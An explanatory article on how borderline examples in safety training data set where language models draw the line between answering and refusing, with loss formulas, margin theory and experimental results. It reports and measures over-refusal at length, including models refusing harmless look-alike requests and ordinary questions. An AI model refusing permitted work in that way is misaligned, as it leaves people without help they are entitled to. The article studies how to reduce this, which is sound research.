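# How borderline cases in safety data shape what AI models refuse

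## How safety data teaches a model to refuse

AI models learn which requests to refuse from safety data, which consists of requests, responses to them, and judgements by people or other models about which responses are right. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, add this data late in training. By then, a model has learned to continue text by training on an enormous amount of writing, some of it unsafe, and it may answer a harmful question as readily as a harmless one.

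Much of this data is easy to judge, but some requests lie close to the line between what a model should answer and what it should refuse, and reasonable people or models judge them differently. These borderline cases may have an effect on a model's refusals far out of proportion to their number. If so, choosing and labelling them is one of the more important jobs in training.

A model should answer someone who asks which household cleaning products they must never mix, and refuse someone who asks how to use them to make a flatmate ill. A request about what happens if the products mix in a closed room is harder to judge. The person may have just mixed them by accident or may have a victim in mind, and the wording doesn't show which. Askell and Carlsmith discuss a similar case in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave. They imagine 1,000 people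 asking which household chemicals combine into a dangerous gas. Most are probably curious or careful, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can probably tell them what to keep apart and why. A request for step-by-step instructions calls for more hesitation.

### Learning from examples and from comparisons

The simplest training method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects pairs, each with a request x and the response y that the model ought to give, and training makes that response more probable. In symbols, training lowers the average over all pairs of

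−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability the model gives to the next piece of text, yₜ, after the request and the earlier pieces of the response. For a harmful request, y is a refusal. The formula treats it like any other response, and a bare pair of request and refusal contains no reason for refusing. Whether the model connects the refusal with the poisoning of a flatmate or with the mention of bleach depends on what else is in the data and on what the model already knows.

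A small amount of refusal data can teach a model to refuse most harmful requests. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, cite earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the training pairs and the model then responded safely to about 95% of harmful requests. They also trained three small open models on 20,000 ordinary pairs and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful requests, and the smallest more than 75%. But refusals of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous also rose above 20%. For a time during training, the smallest model even had about a 10% probability of refusing ordinary requests, such as one to describe how a hurricane forms.

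Preference training uses comparisons instead of model answers. A preference pair holds two responses to the same request and a judgement of which is better. For the closed-room question, one response might be a flat refusal and the other a warning about fumes with advice to leave and air the room. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a reward model on many such pairs. The reward model gives each response a score r, and training fits the scores so that

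P(people prefer a to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability. The language model then writes responses of its own, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model. It works on the language model itself, widening the gap between the probabilities of the better and the worse response, each measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. With either method the direction of the judgement matters a great deal. If an annotator (a person who labels data for the developer) prefers the flat refusal, training pushes down cautious answers like the one that lost.

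Rewards can also come from a written policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with two reward models. One scores how well a response follows the content policy, and the other scores how helpful it is. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and the reward is their product, so a plainly unsafe response gets no reward, however helpful it is. OpenAI's earlier models had learned a cruder rule, which was to comply fully or refuse outright depending on what the user seemed to intend.

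### Classifiers around the model

A developer can also add a separate classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests to the model or its responses and blocks or diverts what it flags. Anthropic does this for biology questions to Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. When the classifier triggers, the request goes to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). At launch the classifier caught almost every biology question, because the company thought misuse could be catastrophic and did not want to hold back the model for everyone else. Even so, Anthropic reported at the time that its safeguards across all topics triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

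In early August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses, developed new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. Biology diversions fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic kept what it calls a safety margin, which means the classifier still stops some requests that are very likely harmless. Some wrongful blocks are therefore deliberate, and better data alone would not remove them.

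Classifiers reduce how much the model itself has to guard against. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude that it need not act as the last line of defence because there are other safeguards, which leaves it freer to answer the closed-room question.

### The refusal boundary and its two errors

The boundary between requests a language model answers and requests it refuses is blurry, because the model picks its words partly at random and can answer a request on one try and refuse it on the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got at least two of three kinds of response (refusal, partial help and full compliance). Some of the flips reflect inconsistency in the AI judge that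 sorted the responses, and Larsen tested only models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

The instability varied widely by topic. Larsen counts a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses fall into the same category. In a closer analysis, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, and none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Larsen's explanation is that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm, while models are uncertain whether reproducing a protected text does any harm.

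So it makes more sense to describe refusal as a probability. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) write B(x) for the probability that a model refuses request x. They compare it with an ideal T(x), which is 1 if the model should refuse x under the policy and 0 if it should not. The boundary is the zone where B(x) rises from low to high. In the cleaning-products example, a well-trained model's B(x) would be close to 0 for the question about what never to mix, close to 1 for the request about the flatmate, and somewhere in between for the closed-room question.

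A model can miss the ideal in two ways. Over-refusal is refusing a request that the policy says to answer, and its rate is the average of B(x) over those requests. Harmful compliance is answering a request that the policy says to refuse, and its rate is the average of 1 − B(x) over those. Neither rate is much use alone, since a model that refuses everything has no harmful compliance. One model that López-Ávila and colleagues trained to refuse requests for political manipulation came close to this. During training, its rate of unsafe responses on broader tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusals on XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests with alarming wording, rose from 2% to 74%. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures the two errors together for this reason. Developers also consider over-refusal harmful, and Askell and Carlsmith call the risks of over-caution "just as real"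 as those of harm.

Both definitions apply only when the policy gives a verdict. Otherwise, T(x) is undefined, and nobody can say whether a refusal was a mistake.

### Two meanings of "borderline"

Researchers call a request "borderline" either when the model is unsure about it, with B(x) near one half, or when people disagree about it, so that about half of the annotators would refuse it and half would answer it. The distinction matters because evidence, mostly from neighbouring fields, suggests that the requests models are unsure about are often not the ones people disagree about.

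Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial classifier on 142,658 online comments, each with a record of how many human raters had called it toxic. The classifier's uncertainty had essentially no correlation with the raters' disagreement (−0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). For example, it gave a 0.96 probability of toxicity to a comment thanking another commenter for "demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which only 59% of raters considered toxic. Classifiers built specifically to detect toxicity, however, were noticeably less confident on the comments that divided people. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), also on content moderation, reports a partial match between model and human uncertainty.

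In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) counted how often each of the four combinations occurs in images. They trained eight models to name the emotion on a face and compared the models' votes with those of up to ten people per face. The table shows the share of faces in each combination, alongside examples from text. Except for the sarcastic comment, the text examples are illustrations, and nobody has measured both human and model agreement on them.

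| People | Model | Example | Share of faces (Singh and Pakrashi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Sure | How to use cleaning products to make a flatmate ill | 22.8% |
| Agree | Unsure | How to kill a Python process (stop a running computer program) | 5.2% |
| Disagree | Sure | The sarcastic comment about a functioning brain | 33.5% |
| Disagree | Unsure | What happens if cleaning products mix in a closed room | 38.5% |

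People disagreed on a third of the faces where the models did not. That share is probably inflated, because a single dissenting vote counted as disagreement. Singh and Pakrashi also computed correlations, which do not depend on this cut-off, and found weak to moderate ones, between 0.24 and 0.55 for the uncertainty of single models. A model's uncertainty is some guide to where people disagree, at least for images, but a developer who checks only the cases where the model is uncertain will miss many contested ones.

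### Four kinds of borderline case

Requests end up near the boundary for different reasons, and the reason determines what a developer can do about them.

Surface-dangerous requests are harmless but worded like harmful ones. Lu and colleagues use the example of the question about killing a Python process, which any programmer would recognize as harmless. Such requests are difficult only for the model, so a developer can label them with confidence.

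Yuan and colleagues call a request dual-use when the user's intent is unclear and the answer could serve a malicious purpose. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered fully when the question was phrased like an engineering exercise but refused when the phrasing was a little more suspicious, although the information requested was the same. Expertise does not always settle such cases, because legitimate work can involve the dangerous step. Anthropic points out, for example, that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. The closed-room question is dual-use too. Imagining the 1,000 users replaces a guess about one person's intent with a choice of the best response to everyone who might plausibly send the same words.

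Other requests are borderline because the written policy leaves them open. OpenAI (2025) concedes in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, that its overarching goals are "too broad to dictate specific actions" when they conflict. Askell and Carlsmith expect their own document to be unclear or even contradictory in places. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote some. The closed-room question can be borderline for the same reason. A policy that allows safety information and forbids instructions for making toxic gas doesn't specify how much detail about quantities and symptoms is too much.

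Other requests divide people because their values differ. Suppose someone wants help planning a legal but very dangerous stunt. Askell and Carlsmith would have Claude voice concern and respect the decision, while another person might think it wrong to help at all. People on both sides may know all the facts and understand the policy. A more precise rule can tell annotators which view to apply, but writing one means taking a side. In practice these cases overlap with the previous kind, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, because clarifying a vague rule often means making a moral choice.

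Annotators can also disagree over a request that is not borderline. Some misread the task, for instance by judging the user's request when the instructions ask about the model's response. Oesterling and colleagues call these errors operational failures. Vote counts alone can't distinguish them from real disputes. The remedy is better training and quality control for annotators, and rewriting the policy would not help.

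## Why examples near the boundary should count for more

Suppose one number could describe how dangerous a request is, from 0 for harmless to 10 for plainly harmful. Asking which cleaning products never to mix might score 1, and asking how to make a flatmate ill with them might score 9. A developer labels a collection of requests "answer" or "refuse". All the requests labelled "answer" score 3 or below, and all those labelled "refuse" score 7 or above. Any refusal boundary between 3 and 7 fits these labels perfectly, so the labels alone don't determine where the boundary goes.

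A maximum-margin rule puts the line as far as possible from the nearest example on either side, here at 5. If we add the closed-room question, which scores 4.5, the line moves to 3.75 (halfway between 3 and 4.5) if an annotator labels it "refuse", or to 5.75 (halfway between 4.5 and 7) if the label is "answer". That one label determines whether the model refuses requests that score between 3.75 and 5.75. A thousand more refused requests at 9 would not move the line, because the nearest refused request would stay the same.

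Developers don't train language models with this rule, but the losses they use (the measures of error that training lowers) give more weight to examples near the boundary. Under certain conditions, training with such a loss tends towards the maximum-margin line.

### The weight of a single example

Training proceeds in small steps, and in each step every example in the batch pushes on the model's parameters. The size of the push depends on the example's margin m, which measures how firmly the model favours the correct label. It is 0 when the model is undecided and negative when the model favours the wrong label. Under the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which is standard for sorting things into two classes, the push has the weight

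1/(1 + e^m)

This is also the probability that the model gives to the wrong label.

| Margin m | Probability of the correct label | Weight | Examples needed to match one at m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.119 | 4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 75 |

At a margin of 5, a thousand clear cases have a combined weight of 6.7, so they affect training about as much as 13 borderline ones. Supervised fine-tuning works similarly. It raises the score of each token in the target response in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model already gives that token. A model that is almost certain to refuse the flatmate request therefore learns very little from another copy of that example.

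The same weight appears in preference training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the gradient of their loss as

−β E[ σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · (∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)) ]

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and E is the average over all pairs. The implicit reward r̂(x, y) is β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model and β controls how closely training holds the model to that copy. The bracket on the right widens the gap between the probabilities of the two responses, and the σ term is the weight. If m stands for r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l), the weight is again 1/(1 + e^m). Rafailov and colleagues also tried omitting the weight and found that the language model could degenerate.

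When training starts, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every implicit reward is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5, however obvious the right choice is. The margin here measures how far training has moved the model on that pair, so borderline pairs get more weight only later, once the model has learned the easy ones.

### Where training ends up

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that pushes of this kind lead to the maximum-margin rule. Their theorem is about a linear classifier, which multiplies an example's features by a vector of weights w and adds up the results. Some such classifier must sort all the training examples correctly. The loss must be smooth and must fall towards zero exponentially as the margin grows, as the logistic loss does. If the step size is also fixed and small enough, then from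 any starting point the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) grows so slowly, if at all, that the direction of w approaches that of ŵ.

No finite w brings the loss to zero, so w keeps growing during training, and the examples nearest the boundary increasingly dominate. On the severity scale, suppose the line is at 5 and the margin is the distance from the line times a scale factor g, which increases with training. With g = 1, a refused request at 7 has a weight of 0.119 and one at 9 has a weight of 0.018, so a thousand requests at 9 outweigh a single one at 7 by about 150 to 1. With g = 5, the single request at 7 outweighs the thousand by 22 to 1.

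However, it does so very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction usually shrinks only as 1/log t. Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Safety training stops long before that. For example, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) made five passes through 500 examples in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. According to Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, stopping early has much the same effect as penalizing large weights. Under such a penalty, g stays small and the distant examples keep some of their influence.

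The optimiser also affects which line training reaches. Most deep learning uses Adam, which scales the step for each parameter separately, and Soudry and colleagues give an example in which it ends at a different line from plain gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, found that Adam can first approach the line that maximises the margin when distance is measured by adding up the differences in each feature, and reach the ordinary maximum-margin line only much later. The nearest examples determine both lines, but changing the measure of distance can change which examples are nearest.

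### When the features change as well

In the theorem, every request has a fixed place on the scale and training moves only the line. Fine-tuning a language model also changes the internal features that represent requests, which in effect moves the requests too. After a model is trained to answer the closed-room question, the line might have moved up past the question, or the question might have moved down the scale along with other requests the model represents similarly. The theorem can't be used to predict which other requests would move.

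Soudry and colleagues extend their result to deep networks only in special cases, such as when the features have stopped changing and only the last layer still matters. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers a broad class of deep networks in which all the layers train, including some with residual connections, the shortcuts around layers that language models also use. Once the training loss is small enough, the parameters settle into a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, though solutions other than the best one can also satisfy them. The margin is also defined differently, as the network's output relative to the size of its parameters, and it no longer corresponds to a distance between requests.

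Measurements on real models give the simple picture some support. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) plotted several models' last-layer representations of requests in two dimensions. Harmless requests of the kind that models wrongly refuse often lay near the border between the harmless and harmful clusters.

But how near an example is to the boundary depends on which layer of the model is examined. Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open model, to tell 200 harmful requests from 200 harmless ones that look dangerous. They scored it by how often it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. The score was 0.86 at layer 13 but only 0.68 at layer 29, close to the output. A linear boundary at layer 29 would misjudge many new requests, however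 wide its margin on the training data.

### Wrong labels near the line

A wrong label near the line moves it just as far as a right one. If the policy says to answer the closed-room question and the annotator labels it "refuse", the line ends up at 3.75 instead of 5.75, and the model wrongly refuses everything in between. Under the logistic loss, a wrong label on a clear case has about twice the weight of a borderline case (see the top row of the table). Such errors are easier to catch, though. Any competent reviewer would spot a flatmate request labelled "answer", but a second reviewer might make the same mistake on the closed-room question.

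A large model will also fit mislabeled examples. Wu and colleagues point out that when a model has more features than training examples, some line will almost always separate the examples by label, even if the labels are noisy. Training to the limit then keeps raising the model's confidence in every label, including the wrong ones, and its probabilities stop matching the real odds. They proved that stopping training at the right moment avoids this. For many such problems, a model trained this way also needs far fewer examples than any classifier that fits all its training labels.

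Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, asked which examples a developer should keep from a very large dataset if it can keep only a fixed share. For a linear classifier with accurate labels, the best choice is the examples closest to the boundary. If the labels come from a line tilted away from the true one, the developer should instead keep the examples furthest from the boundary, as long as it can still tell which examples are easy. The two lines disagree mostly about nearby cases, so the distant labels are nearly all correct. In safety data, such a tilt could come from annotators who react to alarming wording that the policy tells them to ignore.

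### When clear cases outweigh borderline ones

Clear cases can outweigh borderline ones if there are enough of them. In a dataset with 500 borderline cases at a margin of 0 and 100,000 clear ones at a margin of 5, the borderline cases have a total weight of 250 and the clear ones have a total weight of 669. The imbalance is larger early in training because the model has not yet learned to tell the clear cases apart.

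Whether this matters depends on the direction in which the clear cases push. Chen and colleagues worked this out for a surface-dangerous look-alike, such as the question about killing a Python process. One small training step on harmful requests changes the log-odds that the model refuses the look-alike by about

η (g_refuse − g_answer) · ḡ

where η is the step size and ḡ is the average gradient of the harmful examples. The other two terms are the gradients that would result from training on the look-alike with a refusal or with a helpful answer. In their measurements, the harmful examples' gradients pointed in similar directions and so added up. They also matched g_refuse better than g_answer, which makes the change positive. Every correctly labelled refusal can therefore push the look-alike a little further towards refusal. They don't claim that this is the only cause of over-refusal.

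The obvious remedy, giving the harmful examples less weight, made Llama-2-7B-Chat less safe and only slightly reduced over-refusal when Chen and colleagues tried it. When they halved the weight, the model's score for handling harmful requests safely fell from 0.96 to 0.86 on one test and from 0.98 to 0.88 on another. On the hardest of their over-refusal tests, the share of harmless requests it answered rose only from 66% to 69%. In the limit that the theorem describes, changing the weight would have no effect, because only the positions of the nearest examples matter there. The results are therefore fairly strong evidence that a short fine-tuning run is still far from that limit and needs clear refusals.

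How much clear data a developer could discard depends on how much data it has. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) studies a linear classifier with N features and P correctly labelled examples. When P is much larger than N, the best strategy is to keep only about 2N examples, from a thin band close to the boundary but not right on it. With 1,000 features and a million examples, the developer would keep about 2,000. By the paper's formulas, the error rate would be about 0.02%, compared with about 0.8% for training on everything.

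Two assumptions limit the usefulness of this result. The developer must already know where the true boundary is to be able to pick the band. The proof also uses the squared loss, which penalises clear cases for being too far on the correct side, so discarding them removes a distortion that the logistic loss largely avoids.

When examples are scarce compared with features, however, Dohmatob found that it is best to keep the easiest ones, or all of them if the developer has only a poor idea of where the boundary runs. Safety data could count as either scarce or plentiful. A language model represents a request with thousands of features, and Lu and colleagues used only 1,000 refusals, which suggests scarcity. But a model already trained on an enormous amount of text may need to adjust only a few of those features to learn what to refuse. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of harmful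 examples were concentrated in a small number of directions, and their method uses just ten. If refusal depends on so few directions inside the model, a thousand examples are plenty, and the case for borderline examples is much stronger.

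## What experiments show about which examples move the boundary

Experiments on language models partly support the theory. Training on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones can have a large effect on refusals, although some training methods achieve little. Results for difficult examples in general conflict, and few experiments test requests that people disagree about.

### Early results with small safety sets

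Lu and colleagues trace the early finding that a few refusals can make a model much safer to 2023 work by Federico Bianchi and colleagues. Some of the same researchers released XSTest, the set of harmless requests with alarming wording, that year. Meta's Llama 2 chat models, also from 2023, show why such a test was needed. When Chen and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version, it refused 20% of their XSTest requests and 74% of OR-Bench-Hard, a later collection of harmless requests that are still difficult for strong models.

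Lu and colleagues tested whether training on helpful answers to such look-alikes would reduce refusals. They added about 250 harmless requests from XSTest to a mix of 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. This made little difference to two of their three models. Llama-3-8B answered 59% of OR-Bench-Hard with or without the additions, and the smallest model went from 72% to 69%. Only Qwen2.5-7B improved much, from 34% to 53%. Even after this training, the models refused between 16% and 26% of the XSTest requests they had trained on.

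Lu and colleagues' explanation is that the models represent the look-alikes too much like harmful requests. They estimated how strongly a training step on one request changes the model's output for another. This effect was strong between harmful requests and look-alikes throughout training, so each refusal the model learned carried over to the look-alikes.

They then used XSTest's look-alikes differently, adding a stage before the safety training that pushed the model's internal representations of them away from those of 500 harmful requests. After the same safety training as before, Llama-3-8B answered 85% of OR-Bench-Hard instead of 59%, and its share of safe responses to harmful requests fell only from 93% to 91%. The model also lost some general knowledge with the extra stage, as its score on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, fell from 45% to 39%. The 500 additional harmful requests may have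 contributed to the gain, but the contrast suggests that the training method matters as much as the choice of examples.

### Harmless wording that triggers refusals

A harmful request usually contains a good deal of harmless wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a testimonial video with actors posing as real customers. Asking for help, making a video and endorsing a product are all harmless. A model trained to refuse this request may also associate these harmless parts, which the paper calls refusal triggers, with refusing.

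To extract the harmless events from each harmful training request, the researchers gave the request to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They told it to list those events and then rewrite the request with as few changes as possible to remove the harm. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". They then sent the rewritten request back to GPT-4o as an ordinary question and repeated the extraction if it declined to answer.

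GPT-4o also reworded each trigger at three levels. Level 1 changes only the phrasing, level 2 may drop one detail, and level 3 may drop several. The level 3 version omits the filing cabinet, leaving a general question about obtaining documents safely from an office.

Xue and colleagues then trained two models on a mix of harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with answers. One was an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which its makers had altered so that it rarely refuses. The other was Llama 2, which the researchers trained with a variant of fine-tuning that puts the refusal after a few words of apparent agreement. For both models, harmful examples had a weight of 0.2 in the loss and harmless ones 0.8. The table shows the share of triggers and rewordings that each model refused.

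| Request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

After training on the harmful requests, the models also refused harmless versions of them, but less often as the wording moved further from the original. Part of the decline at level 3 occurred because vaguer requests sound less alarming, and Llama 2 refused them less often even before this training. The increase in refusals over the earlier rates still declined clearly, from 45 to 29 percentage points for Llama 2 and from 68 to 43 for Llama 3. With no harmless examples in the training mix, Llama 3 learned to refuse almost anything, rejecting at least 96% of requests at every level.

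The triggers also helped predict refusals of unrelated questions. Among the ordinary questions in the Koala test set, the ones the retrained Llama 2 refused had internal representations closer to those of the triggers than the ones it answered did.

#### 248 matched examples against 22,000 general ones

If a model learns to associate harmless wording with refusal, training it to answer that wording should remove the association. Xue and colleagues paired the triggers with helpful answers, producing 248 harmless examples matched to the harmful ones. They compared these with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The results below are for the uncensored Llama 3 with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

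| Test | Before safety training | About 22,000 general examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: Koala (ordinary questions) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refused: GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused: OR-Bench-Hard (look-alikes) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Complied: SorryBench (harmful requests) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Complied: HEx-PHI (harmful requests) | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

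The pattern held across four combinations of model and training method, including one with reinforcement learning. Of 20 comparisons on harmless requests, the matched examples led to fewer refusals in 19 and tied in the other. But in 16 of the 20, the model still refused more than it had before safety training. Models trained on the matched examples also complied with harmful requests more often in all 12 comparisons. The largest increase came with reinforcement learning, where compliance on SorryBench was 25.3% instead of 8.2%.

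So part of the improvement may come from the model refusing fewer requests of every kind. To measure whether it also got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, researchers would have to compare models trained on the two datasets at the same rate of harmful compliance, for instance by adjusting the weight on the refusals.

The general examples also did suspiciously badly. The model trained on them refused 96% of school mathematics problems, even though its training data included thousands of answered instructions. Lu and colleagues used a similar amount of Alpaca data with 1,000 refusals, and their Llama-3-8B answered 59% of OR-Bench-Hard, while this model answered almost none. They started from a different version of Llama 3, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the refusals probably had too much influence in the training run with 22,000 examples. With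 a better balance, the matched examples might have had a much smaller advantage.

Xue and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, keeping the method the same and varying only how close the harmless examples were to the harmful ones. They trained on the level 2 and level 3 rewordings in place of the original triggers. Refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6% with level 2 and 60.3% with level 3, while harmful compliance on SorryBench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%, respectively. On Koala, a few hundred slightly less similar examples did about as badly as the 22,000 general ones, which is good evidence that closeness matters more than number. But the increase in refusals at level 2 is oddly large, because those rewordings may leave out only one detail and the earlier test found that models refuse them nearly as often as the originals. Someone should repeat the experiment before developers rely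 on the exact figures.

All these rates come from searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". A polite evasion without such a phrase counts as an answer, and so does a harmless reply to a harmful request. Both error rates are therefore approximate, as Xue and colleagues acknowledge, particularly for borderline cases.

The matched examples are also borderline only for the model. GPT-4o answered all of them, and few people would object to someone retrieving documents legally. The experiment shows that labelled look-alikes are useful, but it doesn't show what happens when the right label is in doubt.

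### How clearly harmful examples pull look-alikes towards refusal

The previous section described how training on harmful requests can push a look-alike towards refusal. To measure this effect on a look-alike x, Chen and colleagues define the refusal-preference margin as

m(θ) = log p(refusal | x) − log p(answer | x)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and the two responses are a fixed refusal and a fixed helpful answer. A positive margin means that the refusal is more probable.

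By the earlier formula, a small training step on harmful requests changes this margin by about η (g_refuse − g_answer) · ḡ. Chen and colleagues split that product into two parts, using the ten directions in which the harmful gradients are concentrated. Let P be the operation that keeps only the part of a gradient lying in those directions. Then

A = P(g_refuse − g_answer) · Pḡ

is the contribution from inside the ten directions, and R is the corresponding contribution from everything outside them. Proposition 1 of the paper states that if A is greater than |R|, a sufficiently small step on harmful examples raises the margin. The proof is short. To first order the margin changes by η(A + R), which must be positive if A is positive and R is too small to cancel it.

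The proposition matters only if its condition often holds. Chen and colleagues checked it on 200 look-alikes held out of training, after each of five passes through the data and with five random seeds. The condition held for 70% to 84% of the look-alikes, depending on the model and the pass, and this share did not tend to fall as training went on. They also compared the predicted change in the margin with the change after actual training steps. The correlation was only 0.24 to 0.37. The formula describes a real tendency but is a poor guide to which requests will move most.

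Some of the pull comes from the refusals, which tend to repeat the same phrases. Chen and colleagues found that the top ten directions held 78% of the gradients' strength when refusals were paired with harmful requests, 57% when the same refusals were paired with ordinary requests, and 29% when ordinary requests were paired with helpful answers. The harmful requests therefore add to the concentration that the repetitive refusals produce.

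#### Removing the shared directions

Because giving harmful examples less weight made the model less safe, Chen and colleagues left their gradients alone and altered those of the look-alikes. From each look-alike's gradient g, which comes from training on the helpful answer, they subtracted the part that lies in the ten directions:

g′ = g − Pg

Discarding part of a helpful example's gradient makes the model more helpful because a step towards the helpful answer can also make a refusal of the same request more probable. For 70% to 76% of the look-alikes tested, such a step within the ten directions raised the probability of a refusal more than that of the answer. With that part removed, the rest of the gradient can favour the answer.

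The full method adds a second component, which pushes apart the representations of harmful requests and look-alikes in the model's last layer. Training used 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 look-alikes. The next table gives the share of look-alikes each model answered, as a simple average over five test sets.

| Model | Before | Plain fine-tuning | With projection | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
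| Gemma-7B | 71.7% | 76.0% | 82.8% | 85.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 61.9% | 85.5% | 87.4% | 90.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.0% | 84.0% | 86.8% | 89.7% |

The gains did not reduce safety on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. After training with the full method, each model handled 96% or 97% of the requests safely, at least as many as it had before the training. AI judges produced these scores, but three master's students also assessed Llama-2-7B's responses to 200 look-alikes without knowing which method had produced them. They found unwarranted refusals in 21.5% of responses after plain fine-tuning and 10% after the full method.

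On both Llama models, plain fine-tuning on 500 well-chosen examples produced about four fifths of the total improvement. For Llama-2-7B, it lowered the average margin from 0.215 to −0.093, which means that the helpful answers had become more probable than the refusals. The projection lowered the margin only slightly further, to −0.118. So the pull from harmful examples exists, but enough correctly labelled look-alikes can overcome it. On Gemma, however, plain fine-tuning produced less than a third of the improvement and made the model slightly worse on OR-Bench-Hard.

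The comparison has no run without the 100 look-alikes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from them. The 200 ordinary examples also taught the models to answer, and three of the five test sets came from the same collections as the look-alikes used in training. On the other two, plain fine-tuning still raised Llama-2-7B's share of answers, from 76% to 92% and from 72% to 88%.

These results look more favourable to borderline examples than those of Lu and colleagues, who added XSTest to the training data. One likely reason is that look-alikes made up 20% of the data here but only about 1% in their experiment. The Llama 2 chat models had also already been through safety training and needed to unlearn some refusals, whereas Lu and colleagues taught refusals to base models from scratch. It may be easier to correct a boundary with a few examples than to place it correctly at first. Both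 experiments used open models of at most 13 billion parameters, and neither establishes how a large current model would respond.

### Evidence that difficult examples do damage

Borderline examples are difficult almost by definition, and some research on preference training suggests that difficult examples make a model worse. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, studied general preference data, which mostly concerns answer quality rather than refusals. They first recorded when a model learned to tell the better response from the worse one in each of 300 test pairs. The order was much the same across runs, even with different training data or a different model, so some pairs seem harder than others.

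Tracking every training step takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used loss to measure difficulty instead. They trained a model on half of the data with direct preference optimisation and recorded its loss on each pair in the other half. They repeated this with different splits to get six models, then ranked the pairs from easy to hard by average loss.

Models trained on only the easier half of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, in order from easy to hard, did much better than models trained on all of it. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's, the win rate rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. The method favours longer answers, which judges tend to rate higher, but the length-corrected score also rose, by 12 points for Mistral and nearly 7 for Llama.

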